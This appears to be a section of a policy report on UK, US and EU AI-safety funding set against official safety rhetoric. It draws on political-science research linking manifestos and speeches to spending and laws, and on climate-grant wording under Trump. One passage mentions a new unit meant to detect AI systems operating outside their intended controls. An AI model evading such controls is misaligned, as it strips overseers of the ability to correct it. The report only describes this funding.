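The Sovereign AI fund, which invests public money in British AI companies, shows how easily the same money can be counted several times. The 2025 Spending Review included up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit. In November 2025, BusinessCloud reported a unit "backed by almost £500m" among measures announced before the Budget. *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) dates the launch of a £500 million fund to April 2026. The sum appeared again in the June 2026 update to the *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* and in DSIT's accounts in July.

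These five mentions almost certainly refer to the same £500 million, so adding them up would give a false total of about £2.5 billion. Healey then added £60 million, bringing the total to around £560 million. The original £500 million was also part of the £2 billion for the action plan, so adding those two figures together would count it twice.

AISI's share of AI spending is more informative than its budget alone, but that share depends on which other programmes contain new money. In the 2025 review, AISI received 12% of the £2 billion and the Sovereign AI Unit up to 25%. Much of the rest was for computing, including a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, a set of public supercomputers. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords about a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Up to £400 million of that was to buy new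 types of chips, which is more than AISI's four-year total even after Healey's increase.

If the hardware plan was entirely new money, AISI's funding rose by half between June 2025 and October 2026 while its share of the announced total fell:

2025 review: 240 ÷ 2,000 = 12%

With the hardware plan and the October package: 360 ÷ (2,000 + 1,100 + 621) = 9.7%

If the hardware plan drew entirely on money already announced, the second figure would be 360 ÷ 2,621, or 13.7%, and the share would have risen. The £621 million is the sum of the items in the October package. The true share probably lies between these two results, and the announcements don't show whether AISI's share rose or fell.

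Adding other programmes would increase the overlap. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over the four years to 2030, or £400 million a year. But that total includes work it will do for DSIT, according to the text published by UKPOL, so some of the money may also be in the £2 billion. Spending on computing can also support safety work, since AISI's researchers use the public supercomputers.

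### How much of the October package was for safety?

The Treasury listed the AI measures for the October 2026 Budget but did not give a total. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) added up the lines. The four security projects come to £415 million: £165 million for biosecurity, £120 million for AISI, £70 million for the vulnerability centre and £60 million for the Cyber Shield. The other named items come to £206 million:

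- £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund
- £60 million for research and procurement
- £30 million for local partnerships
- £23 million for an AI Economics Institute
- £18 million for a chip design academy
- £15 million for a challenge prize

The £621 million total is correct, and the lists in Ingham and Stan give the same amounts for the items that also appear in it. The proportion that went to safety depends on which items count as safety spending.

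| Items counted as safety | Sum | Share of £621m |
|---|---|---|
| AISI only | £120m | 19% |
| AISI and the AI Biosecurity Lab | £220m | 35% |
| AISI and all biosecurity spending | £285m | 46% |
| All four "AI Security" projects | £415m | 67% |
| The four projects and the AI Economics Institute | £438m | 71% |

A useful test is whether the government would want the item even if AI posed no danger. It would not want AISI, because there would be no risky models to study. The £65 million for tracking pathogens and developing medical countermeasures would still be needed, since natural epidemics would still happen. The £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab is in between, because it will use AI as a tool to detect biological threats, but those threats could include pathogens that someone designed with AI.

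Cyber defence is also a mixed case. Criminals and foreign states attacked computers long before they had AI, and £25 million of the Cyber Shield's money is a challenge fund for British companies, which resembles the industrial support in the other half of the package. Without that fund, the broad share falls from 67% to 63%. But AI poses a real danger here, because attackers can use it to find security flaws. According to Stan, Kanishka Narayan told the BBC in October that AI tools had found 500 previously unknown flaws in parts of the public sector.

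The narrow figure of 19% best measures support for research on AI models and their risks. The broad figure of 67% is defensible if the aim is to include protection against misuse, and the governments at Bletchley did worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons. But a consistent comparison needs the same definition for 2023 and 2026. Under the broad definition, the 2023 total would include that year's cyber and biosecurity programmes as well as the taskforce's £100 million, which would raise it considerably. Comparing a narrow figure for 2023 with a broad one for 2026 would greatly exaggerate the growth in safety spending.

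Koopman reports that the package grew on Budget day, with a further £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls, and £24 million for cyber security in hospitals, schools and other public services. Although its name contains "security", the new unit belongs in the narrow category because it deals with AI systems that escape control. With both items included, the narrow share becomes 160 ÷ 685, or 23%, and the broad share 479 ÷ 685, or 70%.

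Koopman puts the full package at more than £700 million, slightly above this £685 million. The difference might be the £10 million a year that Healey promised for research on AI and jobs, since a few years of that would close the gap. That funding has no stated end date, so it is hard to add to the other sums. The AI Economics Institute's £23 million covers three years, and several other items have no stated period. Because the total mixes periods, shares of it are only approximate, and the shares in any single year could be quite different.

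OpenAI and Anthropic also promised up to £200 million for the biosecurity lab. EconoTimes says this consists of computing, model credits, access and technical help, with no cash grants. Including the pledge would raise the broad share of the original package to 75% and reduce AISI's share to 15%. It is better to leave it out, because the companies decide what their own credits are worth and it isn't government spending.

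### Money for the US and EU bodies

Congress's spending legislation for 2024 allowed NIST to use up to $10 million to establish the US AI Safety Institute. NIST could have complied by spending much less. Congress then funded fiscal 2025 mainly by carrying forward the previous year's amounts, and the Trump administration later asked for a large cut to NIST as a whole.

Neither event shows what happened to the centre now called CAISI. A president's request has no legal force until Congress acts on it, and NIST could protect one small centre while cutting others, or do the opposite. Staff can also move between offices without changing the published budget. The informal reporting to the White House in late 2026 suggests that some of the centre's staff were already working on another office's priorities. We therefore don't know how much the US government spent on the centre in 2025 and 2026, or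 what share of federal AI spending that was. Total federal AI spending would also be hard to calculate, because money for computing and adoption is spread across many agencies, including the Defense Department.

The amount the EU's AI Office spends on safety and enforcement is unknown. The office is part of the European Commission, and its costs are spread between the Commission's staff budget and wider digital programmes. It enforces the AI Act's rules for the most capable models but also promotes AI research and adoption, so even a total for the whole office would overstate the money for safety. An analyst would have to separate the staff and contracts for safety and enforcement from the rest.

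The Commission's investment plans are much easier to find. At the Paris summit in February 2025 it announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. Three-quarters of the €200 billion was to come from private investors, so comparing the AI Office's budget with that total would mean comparing public spending with a mostly private investment target.

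### Words and money side by side

The table compares the direction of safety language, from the earlier counts and documents, with the direction of the money.

| Country and period | Safety language | Safety money |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 2023 | High | £100m promised for the taskforce, £27.7m spent on the summit |
| UK, 2025 | "Safety" leaves the institute's name; wording of AI plans changes little | £60m to £80m a year planned for AISI, against £66m |
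| UK, autumn 2026 | Rises | £120m more promised for AISI, £40m for the agentic unit |
| US, 2024 | High | Up to $10m for the institute |
| US, 2025–26 | Falls, then partly returns | Unknown |
| EU, 2024–26 | Moves from ethics to enforcement | Unknown |

Britain in 2025 is the most informative case, because the institute dropped "safety" from its name while its funding apparently changed little. The possible 9% cut is much smaller than someone would have expected from the name change alone. The funding wasn't necessarily generous, since even a level budget buys less every year, and ministers were spending far more on computing and British firms.

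The United States showed the opposite pattern in 2024. Official safety language was common, but the $10 million in funding was only about an eighth of what AISI later received each year. Judged by their vocabulary, the two governments would have seemed about equally committed. Some of the funding gap may come from what the figures cover, since American companies and other federal agencies also contributed to the US institute's work.

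In autumn 2026 the British government used more safety language and also announced more funding. Narayan spoke about a "safer, more secure Britain" on 12 October, and the Treasury announced the new money twelve days later. These are not independent evidence, because the same ministers were responding to the same incidents and Narayan supplied a quotation for the Treasury's story. Announcing funding is also partly a way of showing concern. AISI's headcount would be a better check, and it should be available before the accounts are. DSIT counted just over 100 technical staff in July 2026, so if the £120 million is real and reaches the institute soon, that number should be clearly higher by mid-2027.

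## Does official language predict what governments do?

In Britain, safety language and safety funding diverged in 2025 and rose together in autumn 2026. Two episodes can't show which pattern is normal. Political scientists have compared words with spending and laws over much longer periods, mostly in established fields such as defence, health and welfare. They have found a weaker link than the best-known early study suggested.

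### Party platforms and federal spending

Budge and Hofferbert (1990), in *Mandates and Policy Outputs*, tested whether American presidents spend money on the subjects their parties emphasise. They sorted the sentences of Republican and Democratic election platforms from 1948 to 1985 into 54 subjects, then compared each subject's share of the platform with the matching policy area's share of later federal spending. The link looked strong, and they concluded that the US fits mandate theory, in which voters choose between party programmes and the winner carries out its own. Most scholars had thought American parties too loosely organised for that. Their 1992 companion study linked platforms to spending in Britain over the same years, which is less surprising because a British government with a majority can normally pass the budget it wants.

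Gary King and Michael Laver reanalysed the American data and were much less impressed. Their critique and the reply to it appear together in *Party Platforms, Mandates, and Government Spending* (King, Laver and colleagues, 1993). The model they examined was

spending share = a + b₁R + b₂D + b₃(R × P) + b₄(D × (1 − P))

where R and D are the percentages of the Republican and Democratic platforms on a subject, and P is 1 under a Republican president and 0 under a Democrat. The effect of the Republican platform when Republicans win is b₁ + b₃, and the Democratic equivalent is b₂ + b₄. Budge and Hofferbert had reported the four numbers separately, without the information that readers needed to work out how uncertain the sums were. Twelve policy areas and two parties give 24 sums, and only 10 of them were at least two standard errors above zero. Some of the effects were large. If the Republican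 platform gave 10 percentage points more of its text to education, education's share of the budget rose by 3.8 points under a Republican president. The Democratic effect was about three times that.

Many of the spending shares also had strong trends over time, and two series that drift for unrelated reasons can correlate closely. The 36 yearly observations came from only nine presidential terms, and a platform doesn't change during a term. Splitting the same data into months would have made the results look even more precise without adding information.

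King and Laver therefore allowed for presidents who don't get everything at once:

this year's spending = last year's spending + α × (preferred spending − last year's spending)

If α is 1, the president gets the preferred budget immediately, as the original model assumed. Suppose instead that α is 0.2 and a president wants to raise an area from 5% of the budget to 10%. The area reaches 6% in the first year and not quite 8% after four. Once the model included last year's spending, only 4 of the 24 effects passed the test, and chance alone could account for about one of those. One of the four was also odd, because emphasis on defence in a Democratic platform appeared to raise defence spending about 15 times as much as the same emphasis in a Republican one.

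In their reply, Budge, Hofferbert and Michael McDonald admitted that they had sometimes used causal language, but argued that a mandate requires only that spending correspond to the platform. They also objected, reasonably, that controlling for last year's spending removes part of the effect under study, because from the second year of a term that spending already reflects the president's platform. In 13 of the 24 cases, a platform had more influence on spending when its party won than when it lost. But they accepted that the correspondence came almost entirely from similar trends and cycles. King and Laver (1999), in *Many Publications, But Still No Evidence*, later compared a non-causal link of this kind to the chance correlation between baseball's World Series winner and the party that wins the presidency.

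An analyst can use official language as a gauge of what governments do if the two are reliably associated, even if the words cause nothing. But an association that comes from forty-year trends is a poor guide to turning points, and the claim that governments dropped AI safety is about a turning point.

Later American evidence is mixed too. Ivonchyk (2019), in *Gubernatorial Agendas and Fiscal Outcomes*, used software to extract themes from state governors' speeches and compared those themes with budgets. The governors' agendas were related to spending in some policy areas but not in others.

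### The annual speech to Parliament

The King's Speech (the Queen's Speech until 2022) sets out the British government's plans for each session of Parliament. The prime minister's office writes it and the monarch reads it. It comes far more often than a manifesto and is closer to legislation. Liu and John (2008), in *Policy Priorities of UK Governments*, coded every sentence of the speeches from 1940 to 2005 by subject, partly to compare the speeches with departmental budgets. The main tests since then have compared them with laws.

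*Keeping party programmes on track* (Bevan, John and Jennings, 2011) compared the speeches with Acts of Parliament from 1911 to 2008. Parliament tended to legislate on the subjects that the speeches emphasised. Over time, however, this link strengthened under Conservative governments and weakened under Labour ones, so an analyst can't assume that the same emphasis leads to the same amount of legislation under every government.

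*Party Mandates and the Politics of Attention* (Froio, Bevan and Jennings, 2016) added manifestos, opinion polls and newspaper front pages for 1983 to 2008. About 27 more statements on a subject in the winning party's manifesto, or about 2% of the average manifesto's 1,235 statements, were associated with one more Act on that subject over a whole parliament. The losing party's manifesto made no clear difference.

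Manifestos predicted laws less well in the yearly results. By itself, the governing party's manifesto had a small effect, but the effect was no longer significant once the model included the opposition's manifesto, probably because the two parties wrote about similar subjects. The previous year's laws were a much better predictor. A subject with ten more Acts than another in one session tended to have about five more in the next. Subjects that worried the public also received more laws, while newspaper coverage had no measurable effect.

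In these models, Froio and her co-authors predicted each annual speech from the previous one, the manifestos, public opinion and the press, then used the part the prediction missed. About five unexpected statements on a subject went with one more Act. When they used the whole speech instead, its effect was not significant. Much of a speech repeats the last one, so perhaps only new emphasis carries information. The finding may instead depend on how the researchers built the model.

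The link also appears in other countries. Breunig, Grossman and Schnatterer (2019), in *Connecting Government Announcements and Public Policy*, matched government speeches with nearly 18,000 laws in eight countries from 1983 to 2004 and found that more emphasis on a subject went with more legislation. They also cite a review of 18 articles in which governments had kept, on average, 63% of their election pledges. Such averages usually weight minor and major pledges equally.

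Speeches predict laws partly because a speech that announces next session's programme mentions bills that officials are already drafting. It would predict laws even if it had no influence. Counts of laws also don't show what the laws do. Similarly, Froio and colleagues point out that a party may emphasise welfare because it wants to cut welfare spending.

### How words become action, and why they may not

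Ministers' words can affect policy even when the ministers are insincere, because opponents and voters can hold a broken public promise against the government. Froio and colleagues contrast this pressure with a second one. Voters also judge a government on how it deals with new problems, which gives ministers a reason to abandon old priorities when events change. Andy Burnham's change of tone after the cyberattacks of November 2026 fits the second pattern better.

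Civil servants also learn from official language what to work on. An executive order with deadlines tells them directly, but they can also take hints from a speech when deciding which projects to propose and whom to hire, and a strong enough hint makes an order unnecessary.

Public statements also lead allies and companies to adjust their plans. Dropping Burnham's promise to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda would be embarrassing, because other governments will have prepared for the discussion. A voluntary declaration with 92 signatories creates much less pressure to follow through, because it is hard to tell which of them has broken it.

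Several things weaken the connection between what governments say and what they do. A statement can substitute for action, which is often called symbolic policy, because the audience hears it immediately and may not learn for years whether anything followed. Budgets change slowly, for the reason King and Laver gave, so a government that changes its language in January may still be spending under its predecessor's plan. Staff may also keep doing the same work under a name their superiors dislike less. The best-documented case is American climate research.

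### "Climate change" in American research grants

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of US university research, publishes a title and summary for every grant. In November 2017 the radio network NPR reported that the number of grants mentioning "climate change" had dropped in Donald Trump's first year as president. GBH's *Climate scientists watch their words hoping to stave off funding cuts* (2017) includes the analysis, and WBUR's *Climate Scientists Watch Their Words, Hoping To Stave Off Funding Cuts* reports a 40% drop.

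The story ran on 29 November, so if that figure covers the calendar year, it leaves out a month. At the same monthly pace, the full-year fall would have been about 35%. The decline also began before the Trump administration. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, accused NPR of exaggeration because use of the phrase had already fallen under Barack Obama. NPR's report describes a steady decrease before the sharp drop, so the critics were right about the trend. But the earlier decline doesn't explain why the fall sped up in 2017.

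Researchers told NPR that they were rewording their work. Jonathan Thompson, an ecologist at Harvard Forest, said that scientists he knew increasingly wrote "global change", "environmental change" or "extreme weather" instead of "climate change". Four others had themselves removed "climate change" from proposals or summaries, or had advised students who did. Some scientists said that NSF staff encouraged them to avoid the phrase in the public description after a project was funded. None of those who avoided the phrase had seen direct political interference in which projects were funded.

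A case at the Department of Energy is even clearer. The department had already approved a grant for Jennifer Bowen of Northeastern University to study how salt marshes store carbon. Inside Climate News' *Energy Dept. Asks Scientists to Remove ‘Climate Change’ from Grant Proposal* reports that the day after the grant was publicly announced, she received an email asking her to remove "global warming" and "climate change" from the project's description.

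Climate research as a whole may still have been affected. Use of "extreme weather" and "environmental change" rose only slightly, so those phrases can't account for all the missing grants. The rest may have used other synonyms, or there may have been fewer projects. Philip Mote, who directed a climate institute in Oregon, said that some people had left the field. NPR counted phrases and did not compare the projects that used them.

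The pressure was much greater in Trump's second term. In February 2025, NPR reported that the NSF was searching tens of thousands of grants for hundreds of terms connected with diversity, including "diverse" and "underrepresented" (Michigan Public, 2025). A month later, managers at the Department of Agriculture's research service told staff to avoid more than 100 words and phrases in agreements and contracts, about a third of them related to climate change. The leaked list, part of which the news site Grist published, includes "diesel" and "safe drinking water", so a search for the banned terms would catch a good deal besides climate research.

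Grist also repeated NPR's exercise. NSF grants with "climate change" in the title or abstract fell from 889 in 2023 to 148 in 2025. The article calls this a 77% fall, and so does the reprint in Government Executive's *At the National Science Foundation, 'climate change' is disappearing from proposals* (2026), but the two counts give

(889 − 148) ÷ 889 = 83%

Grist's chart measures change from 2021 instead of 2023, which may explain the difference. These are raw counts, not shares of all grants.

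This time both the wording and the work changed. Grist attributes the fall partly to fewer approvals of climate projects and partly to researchers leaving the phrase out. Trent Ford, the Illinois state climatologist, said that proposals obviously about climate change were getting through "with no problem" if they never named it. Ford's own team had to replace a line about farmers from diverse groups with one about "all American farmers" before the NSF approved its grant. Elsewhere the government cancelled whole programmes and dismissed staff.

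The labels were unreliable before 2025 as well. A scientist at the Department of Agriculture told Grist that the government had cut a project on growing plants without soil because its title included "CC", for climate change. The project had little to do with the climate and was labeled that way to please the Biden administration. Some of the fall in climate language may therefore come from dropping labels that never described the research. Researchers can also keep using a new term after the pressure to adopt it has passed. Austin Becker of the University of Rhode Island switched from "climate" to "coastal resilience" during Trump's first term and never switched back.

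A better test would track everyone who won a grant mentioning "climate change" in 2021. An analyst could record their awards and funding in each later year and ask readers who don't know the dates to judge what each project was about. This would distinguish research that was only described differently from research that was lost, which counting phrases can't do, even with the correction for recall described earlier.

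Ford and Becker changed their language because someone else controlled the grant money. Staff at an American standards agency and researchers who apply for federal grants are in much the same position towards the White House, so we might expect similar substitution in what they write about AI. A president or prime minister has less need for euphemisms, so a change in a leader's own speeches is better evidence of a change in priorities than the same change in an agency's documents.

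### Checking promises against the text of laws

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law*, tried a more direct test in Greece. They collected the transcripts of 233 parliamentary sessions from 2025, found references to 534 laws, and obtained the official text of the 20 that members had mentioned most. They chose three of these laws, on labour protection, public contracts and civil protection, and picked three promises about each from ministers' speeches. A language model, Llama 3.3, compared each promise with the law and labelled the promise fulfilled if the law delivered it, deferred if delivery depended on a later decision by ministers, and contradicted if exceptions in the law cancelled it.

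| Law | Fulfilled | Deferred | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour protection (2021) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Public contracts (2016) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Civil protection (2020) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 5 | 2 |

Antonakaki and Ioannidis conclude that Greek laws systematically put off what ministers promise, but they tested only nine promises, which is too few to support that. The researchers chose the nine themselves, and even a random sample of that size would be consistent with a true share of deferred promises anywhere from 21% to 86%. The paper acknowledges that no legal expert has checked the model's verdicts. If the promises come from the 2025 transcripts, ministers were talking about laws that Parliament had passed four to nine years earlier, and the test would measure how accurately they described existing law.

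The same paper reports that laws full of words such as "simplification" and "modernization" are unusually complex. This sounds like good evidence that official language misleads, but the complexity score is

3 + 0.6 × hedging phrases + 0.04 × references to other laws

with limits at 1 and 10. The formula uses raw counts, and so does the measure of simplification language, so long laws would score high on both even if there were no connection.

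The design is still worth copying for AI, mainly because of the "deferred" category. A yes-or-no test would have to count the British government's promised review of its cyber security bill as either kept or broken, although the review only puts off a decision. An improved version would include every specific promise about AI in a defined set of speeches made before the vote on the law. Two lawyers would judge each promise separately, without knowing which minister made it.

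It would also need a fourth category for promises that never made it into law. Labour's promised binding rules for frontier developers would currently go there, since there is no Act to compare them with. Much US policy consists of orders and voluntary accords, so there the analyst could check dated commitments instead, such as the end-of-December deadline for AI companies to hire external safety auditors.

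### How much carries over to AI

The older studies had too little independent evidence even with decades of data. Data from nine presidential terms did not settle the dispute over the effect of American platforms, and Froio and colleagues warn that five elections and 26 years are short series for their methods. Between 2023 and 2026, Britain had one general election and the US had one presidential election. With so few changes of government, nobody could estimate the rate at which AI safety language turns into spending or law.

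The subject categories don't fit AI policy well either. Froio and colleagues left science out of their yearly models because nobody in the polls named it as the country's most important issue. Breunig and colleagues combined science and technology with energy, transport and public lands. If AI policy belongs under science, the British yearly results exclude it and the eight-country results don't separate it from those other subjects.

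Budgets for AI safety may change faster than those for defence or pensions. Defence and pensions have large staffs, legal entitlements and long contracts, so most of next year's spending follows from this year's. AISI is new and its budget is small, so a chancellor can double it without taking a noticeable amount from anything else, or halve it without much opposition. Spending on AI safety could therefore follow ministers' words more quickly than the older research implies, whether it rises or falls. Laws are slower to follow because a bill on AI has to compete with every other bill for parliamentary time.

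The findings about pledges probably carry over best, because they concern how parties treat specific promises in general. If governments keep roughly 63% of their pledges, then when Labour made its promise on frontier AI, it was more likely than not to become law. The party can still keep it, since the next general election isn't due until 2029, but the odds are lower now that more than two years have passed without a bill and the AI minister is reluctant to introduce one. In the yearly British results, public concern predicted legislation more consistently than manifestos did, so voters naming AI among the country's most important issues may be a better sign of a coming law than another speech about safety.
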